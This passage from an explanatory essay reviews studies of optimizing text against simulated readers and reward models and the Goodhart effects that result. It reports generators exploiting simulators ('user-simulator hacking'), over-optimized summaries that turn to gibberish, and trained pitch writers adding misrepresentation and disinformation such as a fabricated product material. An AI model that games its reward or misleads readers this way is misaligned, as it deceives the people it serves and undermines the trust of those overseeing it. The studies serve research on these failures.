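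Maiorano, who has a commercial interest in tools of this kind, lists several limits. Upworthy's randomization was faulty during part of 2013 and 2014. Without the affected tests, the generic reader still picked more winners, but its advantage in rank correlation with Gemini was no longer statistically clear. The prompts described someone on social media and left out the images, while the real tests ran on Upworthy's own site. On a set of Reddit titles, the panel picked more winners than the generic reader, 40% compared with 30%.

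A study at Amazon had more favourable results for personas. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built 935 personas from anonymized records of shoppers' behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play them. The personas compared pairs of marketing designs from 40 past A/B tests. They predicted the better design in 75% of the tests that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions. A single call to the model without a persona was right in 45% and 65%, respectively.

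The two results are compatible if accuracy depends on the information in the persona. When Benomar and colleagues reduced their personas to demographic facts, accuracy was 65% for clicks and only 30% for subscriptions, which is worse than guessing. Maiorano's panel had only demographic descriptions. Maiorano's readers also scored each headline alone, while Benomar's shoppers saw both designs together. When the shoppers rated each design alone, accuracy fell to 40% and 45%. This is a problem for ordinary best-of-n, which scores each draft alone. Showing both versions together also cancels out a tendency to rate everything too highly.

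The accuracy of 75% to 80% is also uncertain because there were only 20 tests of each type. A score of 75% means 15 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. The figures are probably a little too high, as a winning draft's score is, because they come from the best of several question formats tried on the same tests. With the same format, Claude Opus reached only 60% over all 40 tests.

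### Why accuracy on ordinary text does not carry over

Benomar and colleagues started with more than 90 A/B tests and dropped those with unclear results. They also tried their method on public ratings of books, jokes and films, where accuracy rose with the difference between two items. This is a problem for selecting drafts, because those at the top of a ranking have similar scores.

In the clinic's example, without exploits, the simulator puts 75% of random pairs of drafts in the right order. The two highest-scoring drafts out of 16 are harder to order, even though the simulator is no worse, because they differ by only 0.68 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a random pair. The one with the higher score is truly better only about 62% of the time. For the top two of 1,000 drafts, the figure is about 58%.

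In practice the drop varies. Zerhoudi and colleagues had their simulator rank twelve search systems and compared the result with expert judgements. For 2023 data, the rank correlation was 0.66 across all twelve systems but 0.33 among the six closest in quality. For 2024 data, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.87.

Extremal effects are a more serious reason, since optimization can produce kinds of text that the accuracy test never contained.

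### Text unlike the training data

An experiment with older language models shows how an error can go unnoticed on ordinary text and still be easy to find. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which they would be more likely to encounter. They then checked whether nine models, ranging from simple word counts to GPT-2, gave the higher probability to the sentence people chose. On random pairs from Reddit comments, the models did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with people.

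Next, the researchers replaced words in natural sentences one at a time. The changes had to lower a sentence's probability under one model without letting it fall below the original's under another. In one case, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which the model ELECTRA gave at least as high a probability. People systematically preferred the natural sentences. On these pairs, all nine models agreed with people less often than random guessing would.

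The procedure only had to keep a model's score from falling while it made the sentence worse in ways the model did not detect. A generator's text can get worse in the same way during training, because the reward does not penalize the loss of qualities that the simulator does not measure.

These models are old and small, and they estimate how probable a sentence is, not how a reader will respond, so the size of the failure is weak evidence about current simulators. A developer can still use the method in an audit, by searching for texts on which two simulators disagree and spending the budget for human readers on those. This search won't find errors that both simulators make, which are a separate problem when the generator makes them too.

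Text that is unfamiliar to a fitted simulator often comes from an assistant that behaves differently from the one in its training data. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause of the simulator's errors on such text to how developers label the data. A labelling model reads a whole conversation and describes the user, for example as "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to write that user's messages, given the label. But the user may have become frustrated because the old assistant gave poor answers. Given that label, the simulator will write frustrated messages even when a new assistant gives good answers.

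Suppose 80% of shoppers buy when an assistant recommends item A, and 20% buy when it recommends item B. If the old assistant recommended each item half the time, half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends A would sell to 80% of shoppers. But if the simulator's labels ("buys" or "leaves") keep their old proportions, simulated shoppers will still buy only 50% of the time, so optimizing against the simulator would not reward this real improvement.

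Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them with four others. With a very brief assistant, a standard labelled simulator wrote 25.4 words per turn, compared with 11.7 for people, and expressed negative feelings more than twice as often. With a wordy expert, it wrote 8.8 words per turn, compared with 12.0 for people. The errors also grew with conversation length. The variance in how much simulated users wrote was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those with six or more turns.

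The researchers largely fixed this by changing the training. They labelled the user's state at each turn, using only the conversation so far, and gave the simulator the assistant's instructions. With the brief assistant, the new simulator wrote 11.8 words per turn, and its variance stayed within 7% of the human figure at every length.

Other fitted simulators responded realistically to an unfamiliar assistant without these changes. In the shopping study that Meshi and Goldman describe, simulators trained only on conversations with the helpful assistant showed more frustration with the bad one and rejected more of its suggestions, as people did. This may be because they learned directly from transcripts, without a label that revealed how each conversation ended. Still, a model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones identified nearly all of theirs as simulated.

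The simulated reader can also be unlike anyone in the human data. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from human ones unless the simulated people started with realistic opinions. The less realistic their starting opinions were, the worse the match. The paper also advises against relying on demographic and personality traits alone. A simulator that has passed an audit with typical patients may therefore fail when a developer prompts it to play an unusual one.

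Finally, a text can contain wording that addresses the scoring model directly and affects its score without affecting a human reader.

### Three problems that look the same from the score

Suppose the clinic's sheet gets full marks, but patients who take it home still make dosing mistakes. There are three possible explanations, and we can't tell from the score alone which is right.

The simulator may be wrong about people, predicting that patients will answer the questions correctly when they don't. In the persuasion study, for example, real and simulated people answered the same survey, but only the simulated people changed their minds. The clinic can check for this problem by asking real patients the same questions, and can address it by using a more accurate simulator or optimizing less against the current one.

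The simulator may also accurately predict a response that isn't the one that matters. For example, patients might answer every question correctly and then take the wrong dose at home, perhaps because the questions never covered missed doses. A better simulator would not help, because it would only predict the same answers more accurately. The clinic has to measure something closer to the goal, such as how patients sort their tablets into a dosing box.

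The τ-bench study shows that a convenient measure can differ greatly from what people care about. The benchmark counts a task as successful if the company's database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check doesn't distinguish a failure from a correct refusal, for example. Even a perfect prediction of its result would therefore be a poor guide to whether customers got what they needed. Gröner and Chiou had a similar difficulty, because a person might leave a summary unedited either because it was excellent or because they weren't trying.

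Third, the simulator may be right on average but wrong for a subgroup. Suppose one patient in ten has difficulty reading. With draft A, these patients score 70 on a comprehension test and everyone else scores 80, so the average is 79. With draft B, they score 40 and everyone else scores 85, so the average is 80.5. Optimizing against a simulator that predicts both averages exactly will select draft B, which lowers the weaker readers' scores by 30 points and raises everyone else's by 5.

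An audit that reports only averages will miss this. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users misestimate how well AI agents perform for real users and obscure differences between demographic groups. It warns that agents tuned on such users may fail more often for people who communicate in ways that are rare in the simulation. The clinic would need to report results for each group separately and recruit enough patients from the small ones, because a random sample of 100 patients would include only about ten who have difficulty reading.

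Choosing the simulator with the best average accuracy can make this worse. Benomar and colleagues built one set of personas from very active shoppers, who were mostly educated homeowners, and another from a more representative sample. The first set predicted 75% of click tests correctly and the second 60%, probably because the active shoppers left more data to build personas from. A developer who looked only at accuracy would pick the first set, in which renters and people without a college education hardly appear.

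## Training against readers played by a prompted language model

Comparing a simulator with people shows which errors it makes, but not which of them a generator will learn to exploit. To find that out, researchers have to train a generator against the simulator and then ask real people to judge the result. Suh and colleagues did this with a chat assistant. Training against a role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points out of 100, yet people liked it no better than the untrained version. El and Zou trained generators to write sales pitches for simulated shoppers, and people preferred the trained generators' pitches by about as much as the simulated shoppers did.

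### An assistant trained in simulated conversations

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The copies differed only in the simulated user they talked to. In each conversation, the simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, such as making a text more concise, and each side wrote up to five messages. Two judges, both general language models, then read the conversation and the goal and rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Their average rating was the reward. One training run used around 100,000 conversations.

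The simulator trained on WildChat messages and the plainest role-playing simulator both used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The role-playing simulator's prompt included instructions to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an AI assistant's help. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from there. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

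| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fitted simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fitted simulator vs. trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as personal, natural and aware of context, though some found it too long or too literary when they wanted something short. They liked the complete, cleanly structured drafts from the assistant trained with the role-player, but many called its writing stiff and heavy on bullet points. The untrained assistant was concise and direct, but sometimes lost track of earlier details. So training with the role-player changed how the assistant wrote, but people disliked the changes about as often as they liked them.

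All the tasks in this study were writing tasks, where the choice of simulator probably matters most. The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests from WildChat users. Other language models grade each reply against a checklist of about 11 requirements. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the role-player. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant.

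### Testing with a different simulator

A developer who trained with the plain role-player would have seen the score rise from 68.5 to 88.5 and had no reason to suspect a problem. To check whether such gains depend on the simulator, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a held-out simulator, which was not used to train any of the assistants. They fitted it to a later, separate set of WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models.

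They also built two more elaborate role-players. One began each conversation with a real user's opening message. The other did the same and also adopted a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience, careless typing or a habit of asking side questions. The scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with role-player, real openings | Trained with role-player, real openings and personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
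|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because a cooperative simulated user makes any assistant look better. With the plain role-player as the user, all four trained assistants score within 1.1 points of each other, so the scores can't be used to tell the assistant that people preferred from the one they didn't. With the fitted simulator as the user, the same four assistants score up to 9.6 points apart.

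Testing with a different simulator still overstated the improvement. The assistant trained with the plain role-player gained 12.0 points with the fitted simulator and 11.9 with the held-out one, but people saw no improvement over the untrained assistant. One possible reason is that these scores are the training reward measured on new conversations. If the assistant had learned to write in a way that raises the judges' scores but doesn't help users, its score would rise with every simulator. On WildBench, which three other models graded, this assistant beat the untrained one in only 55.4% of comparisons, which is closer to the human result. A developer can therefore use a held-out simulator to compare trained assistants, but a higher score than the untrained assistant's is weak evidence that people will notice a difference.

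*LOGIGEN* (2026) found the same problem in AI agents and calls it "user-simulator hacking". An agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little earned higher rewards and reached them sooner, but testing with a different model as the user revealed overoptimization. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a 9-billion-parameter simulator, itself trained on human conversations, outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with all nine simulated users held out of training.

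### Real openings, personas and larger simulators

The WildBench results help to show which features of a simulator matter. The share of requirements that each assistant met was:

| Training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% |
| Role-player, real openings | 56.6% |
| Role-player, real openings and personas | 57.7% |
| Fitted simulator | 61.5% |

Using real opening messages closes 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the plain role-player and the fitted simulator. Adding personas closes another 1.1 points, but they may not have helped at all, because the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with only real openings in 51.0% (± 2.8 points) of direct comparisons.

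Conversations with the fitted simulator began with real messages, while the plain role-player wrote its own openings. The real openings may therefore explain some of the advantage that people in the human study saw in the assistant trained with the fitted simulator. Any developer with a log of real requests could give such openings to a role-player. The researchers didn't test the assistants trained with the two better role-players on people, so the 50.6% applies only to the assistant trained with the plain one.

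Using a stronger model as the role-player made little difference. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona version with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original. Assistants trained with fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. The researchers suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluent messages but not more typical ones, whereas a larger fitted model imitates real users more closely. The larger fitted models were better at predicting what real users wrote next, which supports the claim about fitted models.

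WildBench may exaggerate the advantage of fitting, because its requests and the fitted simulator's training data both come from WildChat. The advantage also varies between experiments. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the WildBench test with a smaller assistant, of 1.5 billion parameters, and simulators built from Google's Gemma models. All the training conversations began with real messages. When a separate judge provided the reward, training with the prompted simulator raised the share of requirements the assistant met from 28.8% to 39.8%, and training with an ordinary fitted simulator raised it to 40.6%. This gap of 0.8 points is smaller than the 5.1 points in the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, who also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The two experiments used different models as simulators,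 judges and graders, so it is unclear which difference explains the smaller gap.

### Unfamiliar conversations or a faulty reward

In the clinic's loop, the simulated patient's answers determine the score. In this experiment, the simulated user only wrote the user's side of the conversation, and the judges set the reward. The assistant could have failed with people because it learned to score well with the judges, or because it trained on conversations unlike the ones people have.

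*User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes how prompted users can be too easy to practice with. A simulated student grasps any explanation immediately, so a tutor model trained with it doesn't need to learn to explain well. A simulated patient volunteers every relevant symptom, so a doctor model doesn't learn which questions to ask. A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable coffee machine, so the assistant never learns to ask what the shopper cares about. The essay illustrates these behaviors with sample dialogues but doesn't measure how they affect the trained models.

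Several results from Suh and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar conversations explain at least part of the failure. Every assistant had the same judges, and people preferred the one trained with the fitted simulator. Judge errors therefore can't explain the difference between the assistants unless the role-player's conversations made those errors easier to exploit.

The researchers also trained an assistant without any simulator. It read the beginning of a real WildChat conversation and wrote only the next reply, which the same judges rated. On WildBench, this assistant beat the untrained one 67.9% of the time and the one trained with the plain role-player 63.0% of the time, and roughly tied with the one trained with the fitted simulator. The judges' ratings were a useful reward when the conversations were real. But WildBench also asks for a single reply to a real conversation, which favours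 this kind of training. No people tested this assistant.

Another comparison tracked ratings as conversations got longer for two assistants, one trained with the fitted simulator and the other with the role-player that used real openings. When the role-player acted as the user, both assistants' ratings stayed about the same. When the fitted simulator acted as the user, both assistants' ratings fell, and they fell much faster for the assistant trained with the role-player. Role-players also almost never ended a conversation, while the fitted simulator usually stopped when the real user had. An assistant trained with a role-player therefore had little practice with users who become difficult or leave.

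Naous and colleagues varied the source of the reward directly. They trained a fitted simulator to rate the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5 before writing its next message, and prompted an ordinary model to do the same. They then used either these ratings or those of a separate judge as the reward:

| Simulated user | Reward from separate judge | Reward from simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 39.8% | 40.5% |
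| Fitted, with ratings | 41.1% | 41.4% |

The figures are again shares of WildBench requirements met. Changing the source of the reward or the simulator made little difference. But a language model graded these replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have agreed with its grades.

Training against a role-playing simulator can also improve an assistant for real people. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-based assistant with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the training increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Suh and colleagues took their basic role-playing prompt, judge instructions and study protocol from this work, so the different outcomes are surprising.

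The reward may be part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues rewarded the assistant partly for how closely the finished document matched a real article, a measure that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and penalized long conversations. Their training also included document writing, the task later tested with people, while the other experiment trained on general conversations and used a different base model. Wu and colleagues compared several rewards in simulation, but neither study varied these features separately in its tests with people, so any of them could be responsible.

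### Sales pitches for simulated shoppers

El and Zou studied single messages, in this case one-paragraph pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. The generators were a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters. El and Zou prompted them to encourage people to buy while staying true to the product description. GPT-4o-mini played 20 shoppers, each with a short biography. Some biographies describe film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each shopper read two pitches, commented on them and chose one product.

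The researchers trained each generator in two ways. One version learned to write the pitches that most shoppers chose, and the other also learned to predict the shoppers' comments. The researchers used the same procedure to produce campaign statements from candidates' biographies for simulated voters, and social media posts from news articles for simulated users.

On new products, the simulated shoppers chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the untrained model's about 56% of the time with either training method. The Qwen model's pitches barely improved, winning 50.1% and 50.5% of the time. In elections and social media, all the trained versions won 52.4% to 57.5% of comparisons.

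GPT-4o then checked the messages for several faults. For false or misleading content, the shares of messages with a fault were:

| Fault | Generator | Untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
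| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Disinformation fell in the Llama model's social media posts, even though simulated users preferred the trained versions' posts. It rose everywhere else, as did misrepresentation. Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also became more common with both generators and both methods.

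El and Zou also trained against a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training still increased the simulated win rates in every case. Misrepresentation and populist language also rose in every case, but 7 of the 12 other measurements fell, and the average change in campaign disinformation was zero. The harmful side effects therefore depend on which people the simulator plays.

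Two other details make the link between persuasion and dishonesty less certain. When the Qwen model was trained only on choices, its misrepresentation rose by more than half, although its pitches hardly sold any better. The check for disinformation detects only numbers that are missing from the source, such as a post's count of 80 deaths when the article gives at least 78, so it misses false statements that contain no numbers.

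El and Zou compare the trained generators with untrained ones and with each other, but not with a generator fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would have shown how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. The Qwen model's social media posts suggest that fine-tuning itself caused some of the change. Choosing between two drafts can at most double the share of disinformation among the chosen drafts, but the share in the trained generator's posts nearly tripled.

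### What shoppers preferred and what they could not check

For the test with people, El and Zou used the Llama model trained on choices and comments. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Each person judged about half the products. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

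The result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the calculation treats all 925 answers as independent. About 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and they probably tended to agree. If answers about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.02. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 0.08, above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

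The question also doesn't show whether people would have been happy with the product. In one example from the paper, a trained generator advertises a watch case made of soft silicone, though the product description never mentions silicone. A person who compares only the two pitches can't detect this, and may well prefer the more specific one. The simulated shoppers weren't told to check the pitches against the description either, so both groups could reward a false claim without knowing it. Real customers might find out later and return the product, and El and Zou note that feedback from real users might reduce fabrication for this reason.

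However, misrepresentation rose only slightly in the generator that people tested, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and two of the three runs gave 2.54% both before and after training. The experiment shows that a simulator can predict people's preferences without accounting for accuracy, but it doesn't show that misrepresentation made these pitches more attractive.

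### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Chat assistant | Sales pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Conversation | One paragraph |
| What the role-player did | Wrote the user's messages | Chose between two pitches |
| Source of the reward | Two separate judges | Majority of 20 simulated shoppers |
| Amount of training | About 100,000 conversations | One pass through examples based on 1,024 products |
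| Result in simulation | Score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 | 55.9% win rate |
| Result with people | 50.6% win rate | 56.2% win rate |

The results may differ because of the amount of optimization, since weak selection is less likely to exploit a simulator's errors. El and Zou chose between only two drafts at a time and trained once on the resulting examples, while Suh and colleagues trained until the reward levelled off. But heavy training alone can't explain Suh and colleagues' result, because the assistant trained with the fitted simulator was trained the same way and people preferred it. Neither study asked people to judge versions with different amounts of training, so we don't know whether the assistant trained with the role-player was better earlier in training.

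The format of the text may also matter. A sales pitch gets one reaction, but every reply in a conversation affects what the user writes next, so unrealistic messages can lead the assistant further and further from normal conversations. The faster decline in long conversations with the fitted simulator supports this explanation, though only in simulation. Wu and colleagues' success shows that a role-player can still be useful for training in conversation. Training with the same role-player on single messages and on conversations, then testing both on people, would separate the effect of format from the other differences.

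The experiments also measured different things. For the sales pitches, people answered almost the same question as the simulated shoppers, and both saw finished pitches side by side. The chat assistant's reward came from judges who rated whole conversations, but people judged it reply by reply while they worked on their own texts. A simulator may predict a quick choice between two paragraphs better than it predicts a user's needs over several turns, but neither experiment tests this.

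The human study with the chat assistant tests the effect of changing the simulator, since everything else about the training stayed the same. The change made a difference of about seven percentage points in how often people chose the trained assistant over the untrained one. Because the fitted simulator came with real opening messages, the study can't show how much of that difference came from the later messages.

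The human results in the two experiments are also closer than they first appear. The confidence interval for the chat assistant trained with the role-player extends to 54.9%, so people may have preferred it slightly. The gap between 50.6% and 56.2% is barely significant if the shoppers' answers were independent (p ≈ 0.04), and not significant if answers about the same product had a correlation of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.11).

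## Selecting text with models fitted to human responses

Fitting a simulator to human responses should remove some of its errors, and people did prefer the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a fitted simulator. But in that experiment, separate judges set the score, not the simulator. In other work, fitted models scored the text, and researchers then tested the resulting text on people. Some of these tests found almost no benefit, while in others people's responses changed largely as predicted, so fitting to human data does not by itself remove Goodhart effects.

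### Readability formulas as writing targets

The oldest fitted simulators are readability formulas, which predict how hard a text is from counts of its words and sentences. *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes one that Vogel and Washburne published in 1928. They used 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked, along with the children's scores on a standard reading test. They fitted a regression that used four counts from each book to predict the average reading score of the children who liked it. For example, each word per thousand that was missing from a list of the 10,000 most common words added 0.604 to the predicted score. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual averages. Later formulas use other counts and tests, but all include some measure of word difficulty and sentence complexity.

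People began to use readability formulas as targets because testing readers cost too much. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, report that the US Navy had about 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 pages a year. Military specifications increasingly required a certain readability score, as did two-thirds of the US states that demanded clear writing in consumer documents.

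To test whether a better score helps readers, Duffy and U'Ren rewrote eight passages from a reading test in three ways. One version replaced uncommon words, changing 26% of the content words. Another split the sentences into simple ones with at most two phrases each. The last version did both. They followed ordinary advice on plain writing rather than adjusting the counts directly, which made the test favourable to the formulas.

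| Version | Words per sentence | US school grade level | Correlation between grade level and correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −0.70 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 | −0.20 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −0.65 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −0.77 |

Navy recruits then read the passages under different conditions. When 230 recruits saw the questions in advance, simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, and simpler sentences did not help. Under a tight time limit, simpler words raised the weakest readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%. For these readers, the original text was about three grades above their reading level, and the fully simplified version was about two grades below it. When recruits filled in missing words, their scores on the original and fully simplified versions differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

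Simplifying the words produced the only sizeable benefit, improving the weaker readers' results by 13% when recruits had to answer from memory without knowing the questions beforehand. But this change had improved the readability score least, and simplifying the sentences as well reduced the benefit.

The formula still predicted results within most versions, and recruits answered more questions correctly on passages with lower grade levels. The last column of the table shows this for the first experiment. The questions could therefore detect differences in difficulty, even though rewriting hardly changed the results. Each correlation is based on only eight passages, so the values are rough.

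Duffy and U'Ren suggest explaining this by the fact that a conscientious writer uses simple words and sentences, but also organizes the material well, gives examples and connects one point to the next. Shortening the sentences of a badly organized passage adds none of that, so this is a causal Goodhart effect.

Long words are often easy, too. Anderson and Davison cite an estimate that 139,000 of the 240,000 words in printed school English are compounds or derivatives whose meaning is clear from their parts, such as "rustproof" and "helplessness". They argue that most children of about ten or older can work these out, while "tort" is short but hard. Under a formula that counts syllables, removing "helplessness" improves a text's score, but removing "tort" does not.

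Splitting a sentence can even remove information. Suppose the clinic's sheet reads "Do not take this tablet with milk, because milk stops it working." If an editor splits it into two sentences and drops "because", the grade level falls, but the patient has to work out how the two statements connect. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) add that the formulas don't measure how familiar the content is, how the writer orders the ideas or how the page looks.

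Davison and Kantor (1982) studied texts that editors had adapted for less skilled readers. They found the adaptations most successful when the editor worked as a conscientious writer and did not aim for a grade level set by a readability formula. Some of the useful changes, such as putting ideas in a logical order or allowing for what readers already knew, had no effect on sentence length. They analyzed the texts without testing readers, and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

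The formulas were also less accurate than they seemed. They explained 60% to 80% or more of the variation in results, but these results were usually averages for whole school grades on texts of widely different difficulty. When researchers repeated one study with only seventh graders and texts suited to them, the share fell from over 80% to between 20% and 40%. Anderson and Davison guess that it would be around 10% for individual readers. A formula has even less information to use when it compares drafts of the same leaflet.

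Writers and researchers still use these formulas. Language Portal of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* warns plain-language writers that rewriting to lower the grade level does not increase comprehension. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) examines how readability measures relate to human judgements of computer-simplified text.

### Summaries that improved and then got worse

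A reward model learns from whole texts, so it can respond to much more than word and sentence counts. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained one on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They hired about 80 contractors to make such choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train language models to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty on KL divergence.

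This worked well at first. People preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters themselves 70% of the time. Some of the advantage came from length, because the contractors tended to prefer longer summaries and the trained models learned to write the longest ones allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the figure to 65%. The same model also summarized news articles well, although the articles were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and the model had received no human feedback on news summaries.

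To find out how far they could optimize against the reward model, the researchers varied the strength of the penalty and had the contractors judge the results. With more optimization, the summaries improved and then got worse, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues later measured with a model in place of human judges. The summaries that people liked best had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones.

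With more optimization, the text got much worse. In one post, a 28-year-old snowboarder asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. An over-optimized summary of the post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in swearing. Any reader would see that something had gone wrong, but the reward model scored such text highly.

The judges came from the contractors whose preferences the reward model was supposed to predict, so a difference in audience probably doesn't explain the decline. The reward model had learned from a narrow range of summaries, and optimization moved the text out of that range. A developer can watch for this by checking where an optimized text's score falls among the scores of texts that people have already judged. But the 99th percentile was the turning point for one reward model and one kind of text,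 and the limit could be lower for others.

### Sentences chosen to raise or lower brain activity

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, had more success with much stronger selection. They looked for sentences that would raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers ran the same sentences through GPT2-XL, an older language model, and fitted a linear regression to predict the five people's average response from the model's internal activations.

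The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38 on sentences left out of the fitting. Even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.56, because the measurements are noisy.

The fitted model then scored about 1.8 million sentences from existing collections of text. The researchers kept the 250 with the highest predicted response, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". They also tried a second method, in which a program altered a random sentence step by step to push its predicted response up or down. New participants read the results. Compared with the response to the original kind of sentence, the changes were:

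| Method | New participants | Sentences meant to raise the response | Sentences meant to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from existing text, shown in mixed order | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Chosen from existing text, shown in blocks of one type | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Altered by a program, shown in mixed order | 2 | +57% | No reduction |

The sentences chosen from existing text had the intended effect in both tests, though the size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers presented the sentences. Few people participated, but each read hundreds of sentences.

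In the mixed-order test with three people, predicted and observed responses correlated at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences. Noise and variation between people would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.62. For the original 1,000 sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30, out of a possible 0.39. Relative to these limits, the model did nearly as well with the selected sentences included.

The selected sentences probably still fell short of their predicted effect. Their predictions cluster towards the two ends of a scale from about −0.6 to 0.6 standard deviations, but the observed gap between the groups averaged 0.57. The regressional effect would explain some shortfall.

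It is surprising that the shortfall was not worse. The selection kept 250 of 1.8 million sentences, or one in 7,200, which is a KL divergence of about 8.9 nats from the whole collection. The predictions for the selected sentences were also far outside the range of predictions for the training sentences. An extremal effect could easily have reversed the result.

The researchers' choice of ridge regression may have helped. It penalizes large weights, which keeps predictions from becoming too extreme. The penalty is mathematically equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are near zero, so it resembles the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for inflated estimates.

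The source of the sentences probably mattered as well. A search through existing text can find strange sentences, but it can't build one that exploits the model's errors. The program that altered sentences could, and it often produced something close to a list of words, a kind of text the model had never been fitted to. Tuckute and colleagues think this is the most likely reason those sentences failed to lower the response. Golan and colleagues found similar failures when they changed sentences word by word to suit a language model.

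The fitted model also seems to capture properties that affect how people process language. People's brains responded more strongly to improbable sentences, and most strongly to those in the middle of the range for grammar and plausibility. Such sentences are odd enough to take effort but still recognizable as language. Regressions that used only a sentence's improbability predicted these responses much less accurately than the regression based on GPT2-XL.

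A strong brain response doesn't show that a sentence is well written. A clinic that used it to measure understanding would end up choosing sentences like the one about Turin.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

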